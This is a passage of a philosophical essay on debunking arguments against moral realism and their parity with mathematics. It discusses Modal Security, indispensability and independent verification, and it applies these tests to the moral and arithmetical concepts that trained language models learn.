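A debunker might accept the result about rocks and say that it matters little. Someone walking in the dark needs to know that something hard is in the way, and that belief varies with the facts whether or not the particles make up a rock. This resembles the reply about the two lions, where the ancestor needed to be right about lions and could do without numbers. It is a reasonable defence of everyday knowledge, but the debunker who gives it concedes that the rule about when particles make up a rock is in the same position as the rule about when an act is wrong. The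 debunker then has to explain why only the second rule matters. One possible explanation is that we can do without the first. Nobody's plans depend on whether rocks are more than their particles, whereas a person deciding whether to keep a promise may care a good deal about whether breaking it would really be wrong.

### Assuming that the beliefs are true

Clarke-Doane's argument assumes that our basic moral beliefs are true. If they are false, they are neither sensitive nor safe, because we believe them falsely in the actual world. A debunker may think this assumption begs the question.

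Clarke-Doane answers that explanations of why perception is reliable also assume some of the beliefs at issue. Biologists can explain why our eyes give us mostly true beliefs about predators and fruit, but they learned about eyes, predators and fruit by looking. If an explanation of reliability could not assume any of the beliefs at issue, nobody could explain why perception is reliable either.

Korman and Locke reject Clarke-Doane's overall position, but they agree that the charge of begging the question fails. If we could not rely on any claim that an opponent disputes, we would have to give up all our beliefs as soon as we met a sceptic who disputed them all. We also cannot require independent evidence that a source is reliable before trusting it, because that evidence would come from another source, which would need evidence of its own. They conclude that we are entitled to trust some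 sources by default until something defeats the entitlement, and they think the debunker's information about the origins of moral belief does defeat it.

Koon offers an example in which information of this kind seems to do so. Explorers meet an alien species, much like humans, that feels a strong obligation to stay out of certain regions of its planet. The explorers find strange plants and vast underground deposits of lead there, but nothing that would explain the obligation. They conclude that the lead was once radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' reproductive cells, and that selection favoured those who kept away. Once the aliens hear this, it seems unreasonable for them to keep believing that the regions are forbidden. Yet they could copy Clarke-Doane's argument and say that the rules about forbidden regions are necessary truths, and that selection made it inevitable that they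 would believe them.

Clarke-Doane considers a similar objection about astrology and suggests that we should never have granted that the astrologers' beliefs were justified or true. That is plausible for astrology but harder to say about Koon's aliens, who trusted intuitions they had from birth and shared with everyone around them, much as we trust our moral intuitions.

Koon argues that a belief loses its justification if the balance of independent evidence suggests that the faculty behind it is unreliable. Visual beliefs keep their justification because everything we know about evolution suggests that selection favoured seeing accurately. Moral beliefs lose theirs, in Koon's view, because selection favoured the moral sense for promoting cooperation and no other faculty can confirm that it is reliable. This account also identifies a difference between perception and morality that Clarke-Doane's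 comparison leaves out. We have to rely on each faculty to defend it, but what we learn through perception about its origins gives us reason to trust it.

It is even less clear that anyone is entitled to trust a model's moral judgments by default. Korman and Locke count testimony among the sources we may trust by default, but someone checking whether a model's moral rules are reliable can hardly start by assuming they are true.

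### Modal Security and its critics

Clarke-Doane sums up the argument in a principle called Modal Security. In the simplest version that Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. The motivation is that it is hard to see how we could be obliged to give up beliefs when nothing threatens our judgment that they were almost bound to be true. If the principle is right and the debunker's evidence gives us no such reason for doubt, it undermines neither moral nor mathematical beliefs.

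Critics look for beliefs that are safe and sensitive but that some discovery still undermines. In one case that Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss, a man uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it got stuck ten numbers ago and has answered "prime" ever since. All ten numbers were in fact prime. They could not have failed to be prime, and the stuck machine could not have answered differently. But his method was unsafe, because he could easily have typed in 91, which the machine would have wrongly labeled prime.

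Korman and Locke give a harder case. Jack believes that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber because some Martians told him so. He then learns that the Martians had done no physics. They chose the word "proton" because they liked its sound, and a law of Martian psychology ensured that they would choose it. Jack could argue that he could not easily have been wrong, because the laws of physics guarantee that protons cause the streaks and Martian psychology guaranteed that he would believe it. He should still drop the belief. Korman and Locke think the reason is simply that the facts about protons do not explain why he holds it. They conclude that learning of a missing explanatory connection undermines a belief directly, whatever it implies about safety. Faraci (2019), in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, defends the related view that a belief is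 true by more than coincidence only if it has the right sort of explanatory relation to the truth.

Clarke-Doane and Baras think such intuitions come from ordinary cases, where beliefs unconnected to the facts are also unreliable. If you hallucinate a glass of water, the lack of connection matters because hallucinating is a bad way to find out about glasses. They would rather have a safe and sensitive belief with no connection to the truth than a connected belief that is neither safe nor sensitive. They could also treat Jack like the man with the computer. If Martians say things because they like the words, believing whatever they say is a method that would easily produce false beliefs about similar matters.

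This reply works only if we describe Jack's method in that way, and philosophers have no agreed rule for describing methods. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that some description will always make our moral beliefs unsafe, and that another will make them safe if they are true. This makes Modal Security hard to refute, but also hard to use against a debunker.

*Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking* (Korman and Locke, 2023) argues that the principle would not stop debunkers even if it were true. Suppose you believe that promises create obligations, and also that this belief is safe. Your reason for thinking it safe includes the belief itself, since you assume that promises create obligations in nearby worlds too. So anything that undermines the moral belief also undermines your belief that it is safe. Korman and Locke call this "defeat trickles up". A debunker can therefore accept that undermining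 evidence must cast doubt on safety, and say that the evidence about evolution does so by undermining the moral beliefs first.

Defenders could strengthen the principle to say that evidence undermines a belief only if it is positive evidence that the belief is unsafe or insensitive. But this version gets easy cases wrong. Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she believes him because Ben vouches for him. She then learns that Ben is untrustworthy. For all she knows, Abe may still be reliable, so she has no evidence that her belief is unsafe, but she has lost her reason for holding it. Clarke-Doane and Baras noticed this kind of problem and added that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that it is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke point out that debunkers can use this new clause to restore their argument.

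This is a strong objection to using Modal Security to defend moral beliefs, but it does not show that the evolutionary evidence undermines those beliefs. To show that, Korman and Locke rely on an explanatory constraint. Roughly, you should suspend a belief if you think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts of the kind it is about. The constraint allows you to infer from a fire in the grate that smoke is leaving the chimney, because your past experience of smoke and chimneys explains the belief. Korman and Locke acknowledge that they still have to say which facts a belief is "about". If the belief that the sun will set in the west is about the future, the constraint wrongly forbids it. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* argues that the constraint is implausible on a narrow reading and poses no problem for non-naturalist realists on a wide one.

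Even if some version of the constraint survives, it does not obviously separate moral beliefs from arithmetical ones. A realist who thinks that numbers have no effects must say whether facts about numbers help explain anyone's arithmetical beliefs, and the case of the two lions gives some reason to doubt that they do. The constraint separates both kinds of belief from beliefs about fires and rocks more clearly than it separates them from each other.

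### Applying the tests to trained models

We can treat a model's stable disposition to give a certain answer as a belief, but we still have to decide which method produced it. The method could be running a particular finished network. In nearby worlds that network has the same parameters, so it gives much the same answer to the same question. Or the method could be training a network of that kind. Then nearby worlds include those in which the developers used a different random seed (a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the text), architecture or corpus. The second option suits the debunking argument better because that argument is about what training produces.

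To test fairly whether a trained belief is sensitive to the facts, we vary the facts, let the writers respond to the change, and train the model on what they would have written. If we vary the facts but keep the corpus the same, every trained belief counts as insensitive, including the belief about lead's melting point, because the facts affect the model only through the text.

| Trained belief | Sensitive? | Safe? |
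|---|---|---|
| Moral rule: hurting animals for fun is wrong | Trivially, if true and necessary. Not if we count every world we can imagine. | If true, yes for rules that nearly all plausible corpora support. Contested rules may vary with the corpus. |
| Moral verdict: this act was wrong | Yes, if the rule behind it is true and the model responds to the relevant details of the act. | Only if the model has a safe rule and applies it reliably. |
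| Sum: 36 + 59 = 95 | Trivially. Not if we count every world we can imagine. | Yes for a model that adds reliably. No for one that often gets similar sums wrong. |
| Physical law: gravity weakens with the square of distance | Yes, if the law could have been different and physicists would have noticed and written about it. | Probably, if learned from modern physics texts. Not if inferred from orbits alone. |
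| Ordinary object: there is a rock on the path | Yes, given an accurate report of the path. The rule about when particles make up a rock is only trivially sensitive. | As safe as the report, if particles arranged like that do make up a rock. |

The moral rule and the sum have the same entry for sensitivity, so any difference between them must come from safety. Arithmetic is not automatically safe. Krestnikov's models came to prefer coherent false solutions once these were common enough in training. Fu's group found that whether a network encoded last digits depended on its architecture.

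But safety depends on what could easily have happened. Krestnikov had to manufacture a corpus in which false sums outnumbered true ones. Developers would be unlikely to find one among real collections of text, because people who add badly notice their mistakes when boxes are miscounted or accounts don't balance. Developers could easily, though, choose a corpus with a different mix of countries, religions or centuries, and its writers might disagree with ours about eating meat, divorce or the duties of children to their parents.

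Variation between models trained on different corpora can show that a moral belief is unsafe even when nobody knows the moral truth. Suppose developers train 100 models on 100 corpora that they could easily have chosen. Sixty of the models hold that eating meat is permissible and 40 hold that it is wrong. If the question has a single, necessary answer, then at least 40 of the models are mistaken, whichever answer that is. A model that happens to be right still has an unsafe belief, because the same kind of training could easily have produced the opposite one. This assumes that the models mean the same thing by "wrong". If all 100 models agreed, they could still all be mistaken, so agreement alone would not establish safety.

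The asymmetry between moral rules and sums is one of degree. Agreement across plausible corpora that hurting animals for fun is wrong is probably about as firm as agreement on simple sums, and it is far firmer than agreement on contested questions in economics or nutrition. A model trained only on medieval texts would have false beliefs about falling bodies. Some mathematical beliefs are unsafe too. Clarke-Doane notes that simple arithmetic leaves most of the content of our mathematical theories open, which is one attraction of mathematical pluralism, the view that every coherent mathematical theory is true of some structure. Morality, mathematics and empirical subjects therefore each contain both safe and unsafe beliefs.

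A debunker can answer that the difference is one of principle as well as degree. Writers agree about sums because they can discover their mistakes by counting objects, whereas they may agree about cruelty only because they share an evolutionary history. The debunker may be right, but the tests for sensitivity and safety do not measure what explains the agreement. If every plausible corpus would teach a model that cruelty is wrong, the model's belief is either true and safe or simply false, and we could not find out which by training more models.

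## Indispensability to prediction, to explanation and to the argument itself

Simple sums and the wrongness of cruelty are about equally secure under the tests for sensitivity and safety. A debunker who wants to keep arithmetic and drop morality can instead argue that arithmetic is indispensable. A concept is indispensable only relative to a task, meaning that nobody can do that task as well without it. Arithmetic and morality might differ in whether we need them to predict what people write, to explain what we observe, or to state a debunking argument.

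### Deleting a concept from a model

A model that predicts human writing needs some concept of wrongness. After the words "What they did to the cat was", it should assign a much higher probability to "cruel" than to "generous", and it must make similar predictions about acts that appear nowhere in its training text. It can hardly do so without sorting acts roughly as writers do.

Researchers could measure how much a model depends on this concept by deleting it. Suppose a probe has found a direction in the model's activations, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, that separates acts people call wrong from acts they call permissible. Wherever the model computes an activation $h$ in a chosen layer, the researchers replace it with

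$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. They then compare the loss on new text with and without the change:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{intact}}.$$

A rise in loss is weak evidence by itself, because damage to almost any part of a network makes it predict worse. The researchers would also have to delete random directions, and directions for features such as tense, and measure the loss on recipes as well as on advice columns. If deleting $v$ raised the loss much more than the other deletions did, and mainly on moral text, the model must have been using whatever $v$ encodes to predict that text. Reblitz-Richardson's deletions of moral directions lacked such controls.

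The concept might still be dispensable. To find out, the researchers would have to keep deleting the direction while training the model further. If the loss returned to its old level, the model might have found a way to predict moral text without the concept, or it might have rebuilt the concept along another direction. They would need a new probe to tell which.

Now suppose that the loss stays high. Let $D$ be this result, $W$ the hypothesis that the direction represents wrongness, and $J$ the hypothesis that it represents what people judge wrong. Bayes' rule gives

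$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(J\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(D\mid J)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(J)}.$$

If writers mostly condemned the acts that are in fact wrong, both hypotheses predict the same rise in loss. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds between the hypotheses stay where they were. Some invented numbers show what does change, with a third hypothesis on which the direction represents only emotional charge:

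| What the direction represents | Probability before the test | Probability of the result if so | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 20% | 90% | 23% |
| What people judge wrong | 60% | 90% | 69% |
| Only emotional charge | 20% | 30% | 8% |

A realist could correctly say that the result made it more likely that the model represents wrongness. But that probability rose only because the result made it less likely that the model represents emotional charge, and the odds are still three to one that it represents what people judge wrong rather than wrongness itself. If the writers' verdicts departed from the moral truth, the result would favour $J$, because the loss depends on what people wrote.

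Arithmetic does better in one respect, because we already know the right answers and can choose text, such as pupils' homework, in which the written sum is often wrong. The hypothesis that the model represents the correct sum and the hypothesis that it represents what people write then predict different results. But deleting a representation could not show whether it represented abstract numbers or how many things there are when people put collections together, since both hypotheses predict the same loss on every text.

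A concept can be indispensable to prediction even if it applies to nothing. For example, a model that predicts the records of seventeenth-century witch trials needs a concept of a witch.

### Numbers in scientific explanations

Quine and Hilary Putnam thought that science gives us a better reason to believe in numbers. Roberts (2015) sets out their argument in *Explanatory Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics and Philosophy of Mathematics*. We ought to believe in all and only the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories. Mathematical entities are indispensable to those theories, so we ought to believe in them. Putnam added that it is intellectually dishonest to deny the existence of things we presuppose every day. The argument is meant to persuade people who already believe in electrons for scientific reasons, without requiring them to accept any other kind of evidence.

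Harman contrasted mathematics with ethics in 1977. Physicists use mathematics to explain the observations that support their theories, but, he wrote, "one never seems to need to appeal in this way to moral principles." If Harman and Quine are both right, mathematical and moral concepts differ in the way the debunker needs and the parity claim denies.

Many philosophers now think that an entity should have to do more than appear somewhere in a good theory. They ask whether it helps to explain anything. Alan Baker's example of mathematics that does is about North American cicadas, which emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, depending on the type. Saatsi (2014), in *On the 'Indispensable Explanatory Role' of Mathematics*, goes through the explanation:

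1. Cicadas do better if their cycle seldom coincides with the cycles of other species, such as periodic predators.
2. Prime periods keep such coincidences to a minimum. This is a theorem of number theory.
3. So cicadas are likely to evolve prime periods.
4. In one type of ecosystem, biology limits the period to between 14 and 18 years.
5. So cicadas there are likely to evolve a period of 17 years, the only prime in that range.

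If cicadas with a 16-year cycle once emerged in the same year as a predator with a 4-year cycle, they would meet it again at every emergence. Cicadas with a 17-year cycle would meet it again only every 68 years, at every fourth emergence.

Saatsi points out that we could replace steps 2 and 3 with a single fact about time: among periods of 14 to 18 years, the 17-year period coincides least with others. The conclusion still follows, and Saatsi thinks the explanation is just as good. On this view, the way periods of years line up explains the conclusion, and number theory represents how they line up. Baker and Mark Colyvan reply that biologists do appeal to number theory, and that philosophers should not overrule them.

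Saatsi grants that the mathematics is indispensable but asks what it is indispensable for. Something has a "thick" explanatory role if it is part of what the phenomenon depends on, and a "thin" one if it only helps us to represent or derive the explanation. Only a thick role gives us a reason to believe that the thing exists. This seems right, and it means the cicada example gives much weaker support for abstract numbers, because it is hard to see how a cicada's survival could depend on one.

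Field agreed that if we cannot explain our observations without a certain belief, we should normally hold it, whether or not it is about observable things. He therefore tried to show that we can explain them without mathematics. In *Science without Numbers* (1980) he rewrote Newton's theory of gravity so that it described relations among points of space and time, such as one point lying between two others, without assigning numbers to them. He also argued that adding mathematics to such a theory shortens the reasoning but never yields a conclusion about the physical world that the theory did not already imply. Critics doubted that he could rewrite quantum mechanics in the same way.

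Colyvan distinguishes eliminating numbers from dispensing with them, so even rewriting all of physics without numbers might not satisfy him. To dispense with numbers, we would need a theory without them that is better overall, taking into account simplicity as well as explanatory power. John Burgess complains that existing number-free theories are more convoluted than ordinary ones and have no practical advantage.

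In *Reassessing the Explanatory Indispensability Argument*, Himelright uses Bayes' rule to argue that this standard is too high. Tom and Sarah wake to find the whole street wet. Rain is a much simpler explanation than a lorry with a giant sprinkler, but their security camera shows the lorry. It may have rained as well, though the wet street no longer gives them any reason to think so.

Let $a$ be the probability that abstract numbers exist, before we consider what mathematics explains. Let $m$ be the probability that, if they do not exist, some number-free reading of mathematics with the same explanatory power is true. Since both options explain the cicadas equally well, the cicadas leave the odds between them unchanged. The number-free option is therefore more probable whenever

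$$(1-a)\,m > a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This holds as long as $a$ is below one third if $m$ is 0.5, or below about 0.09 if $m$ is only 0.1. Himelright puts $m$ above 0.5 and $a$ below 0.05. At exactly those values, the number-free option is ahead by 0.475 to 0.05, or 9.5 to 1, however much mathematics explains. The extra complexity is already accounted for, since it lowers $m$.

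The value of $m$ depends on whether a good number-free reading exists. Himelright's own reading treats mathematics as claims about what would be true if there were a vast infinity of partless objects, cut off from our space and time. He translates the cicada argument into these terms and reaches the same conclusion about 17 years, though his premises are much longer. The defence also assumes that $a$ starts below one half. Himelright admits that the defence will not persuade anyone who thinks we can know without scientific evidence that numbers exist.

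This argument has the same form as the Bayesian reading of the deletion test. In both, a rival hypothesis predicts the data equally well, so the data do not favour the disputed entity. A debunker who reasons this way about wrongness should reason the same way about numbers.

However, the two rivals differ in what they preserve. Himelright's translation has a counterpart for every theorem, so someone who accepts it can go on adding as before. If we replace "wrong" with "what people judge wrong", we lose some of our moral claims, because it becomes contradictory to say that slavery was wrong in a society where everyone approved of it.

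### Cowardice, injustice and rudeness

Nicholas Sturgeon argued that moral facts can explain things, and he supported this with examples as well as his counterfactual test. In one example that Roberts retells, a rescue expedition was incompetent and many people died because its leader was vain and cowardly. Other realists hold that a society's injustice can explain the growth of protest movements.

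An obvious objection is that the leader's particular decisions explain the deaths, and calling him or her a coward adds nothing. Roberts answers with an example from geometry. If you throw a bundle of spinning sticks into the air and freeze the scene, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are many more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal. We could instead list the forces on each stick, but the list wouldn't help with the next throw. Moral explanations can generalize in the same way. Suppose Donald shouts "This is utter rubbish" during a visiting speaker's talk, and the audience is embarrassed. A rude gesture would have had the same effect, and "Donald was rude" covers both cases, unlike a description of his exact words.

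Roberts concludes that people who want to do without evaluative properties must take what philosophers of mathematics call the "hard road". Like Field, they have to supply explanations that work equally well without the disputed terms.

The debunker can plausibly explain protests by people's belief that their society is unjust. This explanation is as general as the realist's, and it fits better when people are wrong about whether something is unjust, since they riot over fair taxes that they think unfair and submit for centuries to unjust arrangements that they accept. Another of Roberts's examples is harder for the debunker, because racist or sexist institutions can damage the self-esteem of people who never question them, so a belief in injustice cannot be the cause. The debunker can reply that contempt causes the damage and that the wrongness of contempt adds nothing to the explanation.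 Similarly, the debunker can say that cowardice is partly a tendency to give way to fear, which may have killed people whether or not it is a vice. Roberts assumes that concepts like rudeness and cowardice are entirely evaluative, and acknowledges that this is controversial.

According to Roberts, the final version of Harman's challenge was that moral theories face a problem of confirmation. She thinks that Sturgeon and Peter Railton showed that this version conflicts with Harman's own moral theory. Woods (2017), in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement*, gives what seems a better answer on Harman's behalf. Telling someone that Alaska is colder than California because it is higher on the map can be a helpful explanation, even though maps don't affect the weather. Woods takes Harman to be asking about explanations in a stricter sense, such as causal ones, which improve when we remove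 anything superfluous. If the cruelty of the act and your belief that cruelty is wrong explain your horror at the burning cat, adding that it really is wrong makes the explanation worse. Woods aims this argument only at realists who, unlike Sturgeon, think that moral properties are isolated from everything with causes and effects.

The debunker has to judge mathematics and morality by the same standard. If covering many cases with one concept counts in an explanation's favor, numbers qualify, and rudeness and injustice may too. If only causes count, the standard rules out numbers as well as wrongness as a separate property. Harman's contrast between the two subjects looks strongest when we apply the looser standard to mathematics and the stricter one to morality.

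### A reason to believe without an account of reliability

Even if Harman's contrast holds, Clarke-Doane thinks it shows much less than debunkers suppose. It bears on the justificatory challenge, because we can defend ordinary mathematics by its use in science and cannot defend ethics in the same way. But concluding that moral beliefs are unjustified requires the further premise that a belief is justified only if its content helps to explain our observations. Non-naturalist moral realists reject that premise. They have usually defended their basic beliefs as evident on reflection, as the logician Kurt Gödel did for set theory. And if the premise were true, moral beliefs would never have been justified, so learning about evolution or training could not undermine them.

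Indispensability also does not answer the reliability challenge, including the Benacerraf–Field problem about numbers. Field grants that the usefulness of numbers in science may be a good reason to believe in them. But he thinks that if we could not explain, even in principle, how our beliefs about numbers come to match the facts, that would still count against believing in them.

Some mathematics lacks even this justification. Higher set theory studies infinite collections far larger than any that physicists use, and Quine dismissed it as "mathematical recreation and without ontological rights". Himelright notes that a system much weaker than standard set theory is enough for every current scientific application. Woods suggests that more of set theory might gain support indirectly, because it helps to organise and explain the mathematics that science uses, but takes no stand on whether this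 works.

So indispensability separates some mathematical concepts from others, as well as separating mathematics from morality. A trained model can answer questions about sums and also about very large infinite sets. If arithmetic escapes debunking because science uses it, and science doesn't use those sets, then the model's concepts of them are as open to debunking as its concept of wrongness. Few people who reject the moral concepts would be happy to reject the set-theoretic ones too.

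### What the critic has to assume

Woods traces the asymmetry to the debunking argument itself. He reads Harman as shifting a burden of proof. If we can explain well why we hold a set of beliefs without supposing that any of them are true, we need some additional reason to keep holding them. This demand is modest and leaves open what could count as such a reason.

A critic who applies this argument to arithmetic has to claim that the best explanation of our arithmetical beliefs leaves out their truth. To show that this explanation is the best, the critic must compare it with others by checking what each implies, counting the kinds of thing it requires, estimating how probable it is and weighing the results. All of this uses logic and arithmetic, and probably some of the mathematics behind probability theory. If the critic then concludes that we should give up arithmetic and logic, the argument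 loses the support for its own premise. Woods calls an argument like this self-effacing. The critic also needs at least one norm of reasoning, that we ought to believe the best explanation. But the critic never needs a moral premise, so the argument against morality does not undermine itself in this way.

The case against trained concepts depends on mathematics in this way. We cannot state what a next-token objective rewards without logarithms, or call a match between judgments and facts a huge coincidence without some idea of probability.

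But this protection covers only the arithmetic that the critic uses. A person who doubts GPT-J's concept of addition because of how training produced it relies on human arithmetic throughout, and can give up the model's without contradiction. Woods's asymmetry therefore gives people no reason to treat a model's arithmetical concepts differently from its moral ones. It would matter if a model applied the argument to itself, because the model would be relying on its own arithmetic to conclude that its arithmetic can't be trusted.

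It is also unclear what the protection amounts to for human beliefs. In the 2017 paper, Woods holds that an argument's being self-effacing is an additional reason to keep the beliefs it attacks. His later work, *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, gives some grounds for doubting this. It borrows Crispin Wright's idea that an inquiry cannot give us justification for something it presupposes. Looking around a room, for example, cannot justify the belief that there is an external world, because we already assume this when we trust our eyes. Woods suggests that such an inquiry cannot take the justification away either. If both claims are right, an inquiry that uses arithmetic to weigh explanations can neither support arithmetic nor undermine it. The critic's dependence on arithmetic would then be a reason for the critic not to complain, but it would not be evidence that arithmetic is true.

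The later paper also concedes that blocking the critic is not enough. Woods's main example is a logician who proposes a logic in which proofs do not always chain together, so a proof of B from A and a proof of C from B may not yield a proof of C from A. To make the proposal attractive, the logician has to show that ordinary mathematics survives in the new logic. But the known demonstration relies on chaining proofs together. Anyone who adopted the new logic because of this demonstration would no longer be entitled to rely on it, so it would be irrational to switch on that basis. The old logic is still defective, though, if a rival is better by the old logic's own standards. A critic can use this defect as the premise of a new argument that does not depend on the disputed beliefs in the same way.

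Woods answers the new argument by noting that we use mathematics and logic to add up the strengths and weaknesses of theories, so if we gave them up entirely, we could no longer choose between theories by comparing them. Some philosophers think that moral considerations also help to decide which theory is best. Thomas Nagel, for instance, entertained the idea that one morality is more likely to be true than another if its truth would make for a better world. On such a view, some arguments against morality are self-effacing too. But people who abandoned all their moral beliefs could still compare theories, so Woods thinks this gives morality only limited protection.

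How much we would lose by giving up arithmetic is a strong reason to go on using it, but it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for thinking that arithmetic is true. Hikers with only one map should probably follow it, but their need for a map is not evidence that this one is accurate.

If need counts as a reason, moral realists can appeal to it too. David Enoch argues that we cannot deliberate about what to do without supposing that there are truths about what we have reason to do. Woods mentions this as a possible additional reason and leaves open whether it is good enough. A debunker who keeps arithmetic because nobody can weigh evidence without it should explain why being needed for deliberation counts for less.

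### Norms of evidence as companions

The norm that we ought to believe the best explanation raises a further difficulty, because it looks much like a moral norm. Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, describes how Terence Cuneo used this likeness in a 2007 companions-in-guilt argument. Given the statistics on human lifespans, you ought to believe that you will die before you are 120, even if you would rather not. Moral requirements also apply to us whatever we want, and some philosophers think this makes moral facts too strange to exist. If they are right, facts about what we ought to believe are too strange to exist as well. But if someone denies that there are any such facts, either we have a reason to believe the denial, in which case it defeats itself, or we have no reason to believe anything.

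Christopher Cowie objected that the second half of this argument undermines the first. If we must accept norms of evidence because denying them is self-defeating, he argued, then we have a reason to accept them that does not extend to morality, since denying moral facts is not self-defeating. He compared this to the Quine–Putnam argument, in which a scientist who distrusts abstract objects makes an exception for the ones that science needs. Ramon Das and Richard Rowland replied that norms of evidence only have to share the feature that made moral facts suspect to count as their companions.

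Zhou and Borchert (2023), in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, support that reply with a story. Alice rejects ghosts and ghouls because they are spooky, and she thinks nothing spooky exists. Then ghosts turn out to be indispensable to science. Alice accepts ghosts but still rejects ghouls for being spooky, which is unreasonable because she now accepts that some spooky things exist. Similarly, once Cowie accepts norms of evidence, he can no longer reject moral norms merely because they apply to us regardless of what we want.

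Zhou and Borchert think the same objection defeats Woods's argument, but it seems weaker there. They allow that Alice could still reject ghouls for a different reason, namely that science does not need them. Woods's argument is closer to that one, because it requires an additional reason for any belief we can explain without assuming it is true, rather than ruling out a whole class of facts as too strange. Some beliefs in a class can meet that requirement even if others fail.

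Wittwer uses Woods's idea to argue that norms of evidence are a poor comparison for moral facts when the objection is that moral facts explain nothing. Street points out that evolution can explain why we trust induction without mentioning any fact about what we ought to believe. But to conclude that there are no such facts, we need Ockham's razor, a norm of evidence which says that we ought not to believe in things our explanations do not require. The critic would have to accept this norm while concluding that we should believe there are none. Wittwer expects the same problem for a similar argument against numbers, since applying the razor involves counting the things that each explanation posits.

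Some realists go further and argue that if evolution undermines our norms of evidence along with our moral beliefs, debunkers lose the norm that their own argument relies on, and our moral beliefs are safe. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies with the case of Eric, who has just formed opinions on several hard moral questions when he learns that someone has drugged him. The drug distorts his reasoning about all norms, including norms of evidence, and he cannot feel its effects. Eric decides to suspend judgment on the moral questions. If the realists were right, he ought to keep his new moral opinions, because the drug also casts doubt on the norm he followed in dropping them. That is hard to believe. Learning that one's judgment is impaired in two areas does not restore confidence in either, and Koon thinks Eric should suspend judgment about both the moral questions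 and the norms of evidence.

The case also bears on Woods. Suppose the drug affected arithmetic instead, and the label carried a warning that nine in ten of Eric's sums would be wrong. Eric would need a little arithmetic to understand the warning, but it would be foolish of him to treat that as a reason to keep trusting his sums. Unlike humanity as a whole, Eric would have other people who could do the sums for him.

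Koon also replies that most debunkers are not realists about norms of evidence. Street, for example, thinks these norms depend on our own attitudes, so our knowledge of them is easy to explain. Koon's other reply is that scientists know a fair amount about why moral instincts evolved but almost nothing about why norms of evidence did, so at present nobody can make the evolutionary argument against those norms with much confidence. Koon expects this could change, since norms of evidence may have spread because they helped people learn about their surroundings or helped groups agree.

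This last reply cannot be given for trained models. We know roughly how a model acquired its concept of good evidence. It learned to predict text in which people argue, and its moral concepts came from the same training on the same objective. If a model used its own norms of evidence to judge whether training had undermined its moral concepts, it would be in much the same position as Eric. A person who asks the same question about the model is better placed, because their norms of evidence did not come from the model's training.

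## Independent verification by measurement, proof and moral argument

Eric, whose drug makes him miscalculate, can ask someone else to do his sums. We can check a language model's arithmetic in the same way, and its physics with instruments. A debunker can therefore argue that we trust a model's mathematical and empirical concepts because something other than training has checked the results, and that nothing comparable has checked its moral concepts. This is probably the most natural reason to treat moral concepts differently, but whether it succeeds depends on what counts as a check.

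### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. If you have no opinion on a question and the source answers yes, you should be 90% confident that the answer is yes. Now suppose a second source, also 90% reliable, gives the same answer.

How much agreement between two sources should add to our confidence depends on why they make mistakes. The sources are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning that one got it wrong makes it no more likely that the other did. In practice, their errors must not share a cause, although the fact itself can cause both to be correct.

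Let $c$ be the chance that the second source simply copies the first, and suppose that it is otherwise independent. After both have answered yes, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{both answer yes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{both answer yes})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{c+0.9(1-c)}{c+0.1(1-c)}.$$

| How often the second source copies the first | Odds that both are right | Confidence |
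|---|---|---|
| Never | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| One time in ten | 43 to 1 | 97.7% |
| Half the time | 15.5 to 1 | 94.0% |
| Always | 9 to 1 | 90.0% |

If the second source always copies the first, its agreement adds nothing. Even if it copies only one time in ten, the odds that their shared answer is right fall by almost half. A shared source of error has the same effect as copying, since two pupils who learned from the same misprinted table will make the same mistakes even if they never meet.

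An independent check must also be right more often than chance, and we need some reason to think it is. A coin toss is independent of every source, but its agreement with a source is no evidence that the source is right.

Shared causes matter even more when there are many sources. The 100 models split 60 to 40 on whether eating meat is permissible. If each model were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, this split would favour the majority's answer by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. But models that learned from overlapping text tend to make the same mistakes, so the split could be little better evidence than a single model's answer.

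### Measurement and perception

Suppose a model gives the melting point of lead as 327°C, and an engineer melts some lead and measures the same figure. Misprints in the model's corpus could have made it wrong, and an impure sample or a badly calibrated thermometer could have misled the engineer. Because these errors have different causes, the agreement supports the figure almost as strongly as agreement does in the table's first row.

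The thermometer reading may be slightly weaker evidence, because the people who wrote about lead also used thermometers, and a flaw common to all thermometers would give both the same wrong figure. Physicists guard against this by measuring one quantity in several ways. In 1913 Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the jittering of particles in water, and they roughly agreed.

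The engineer can also intervene, for instance by making an alloy that nobody has written about, so the model has no recorded answer to repeat. Tests on new quantities can show that a model predicts well without having the right theory, as with the transformer that forecast orbits but got the forces wrong.

However, someone still has to read the thermometer, so we are using perception to check perception, as we also do when we explain why our eyes are reliable. A moral realist may ask why we shouldn't likewise check moral judgments with other moral judgments.

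One answer is that we perceive through several senses, whose errors often have different causes. A straight stick half under water looks bent but still feels straight, because the bending of light affects sight and not touch. We learned this through perception too, so it won't persuade anyone who suspects that all our senses fail together, as they might in a dream. Perception is no better protected against that doubt than moral judgment is.

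Measurement holds up better than moral reflection against more ordinary doubts. An engineer who is certain that lead melts at 400°C will still see it melt at 327°C. Moral reflection produces fewer surprises of this kind, although people sometimes find, reluctantly, that they can't accept what their principles imply about a particular case.

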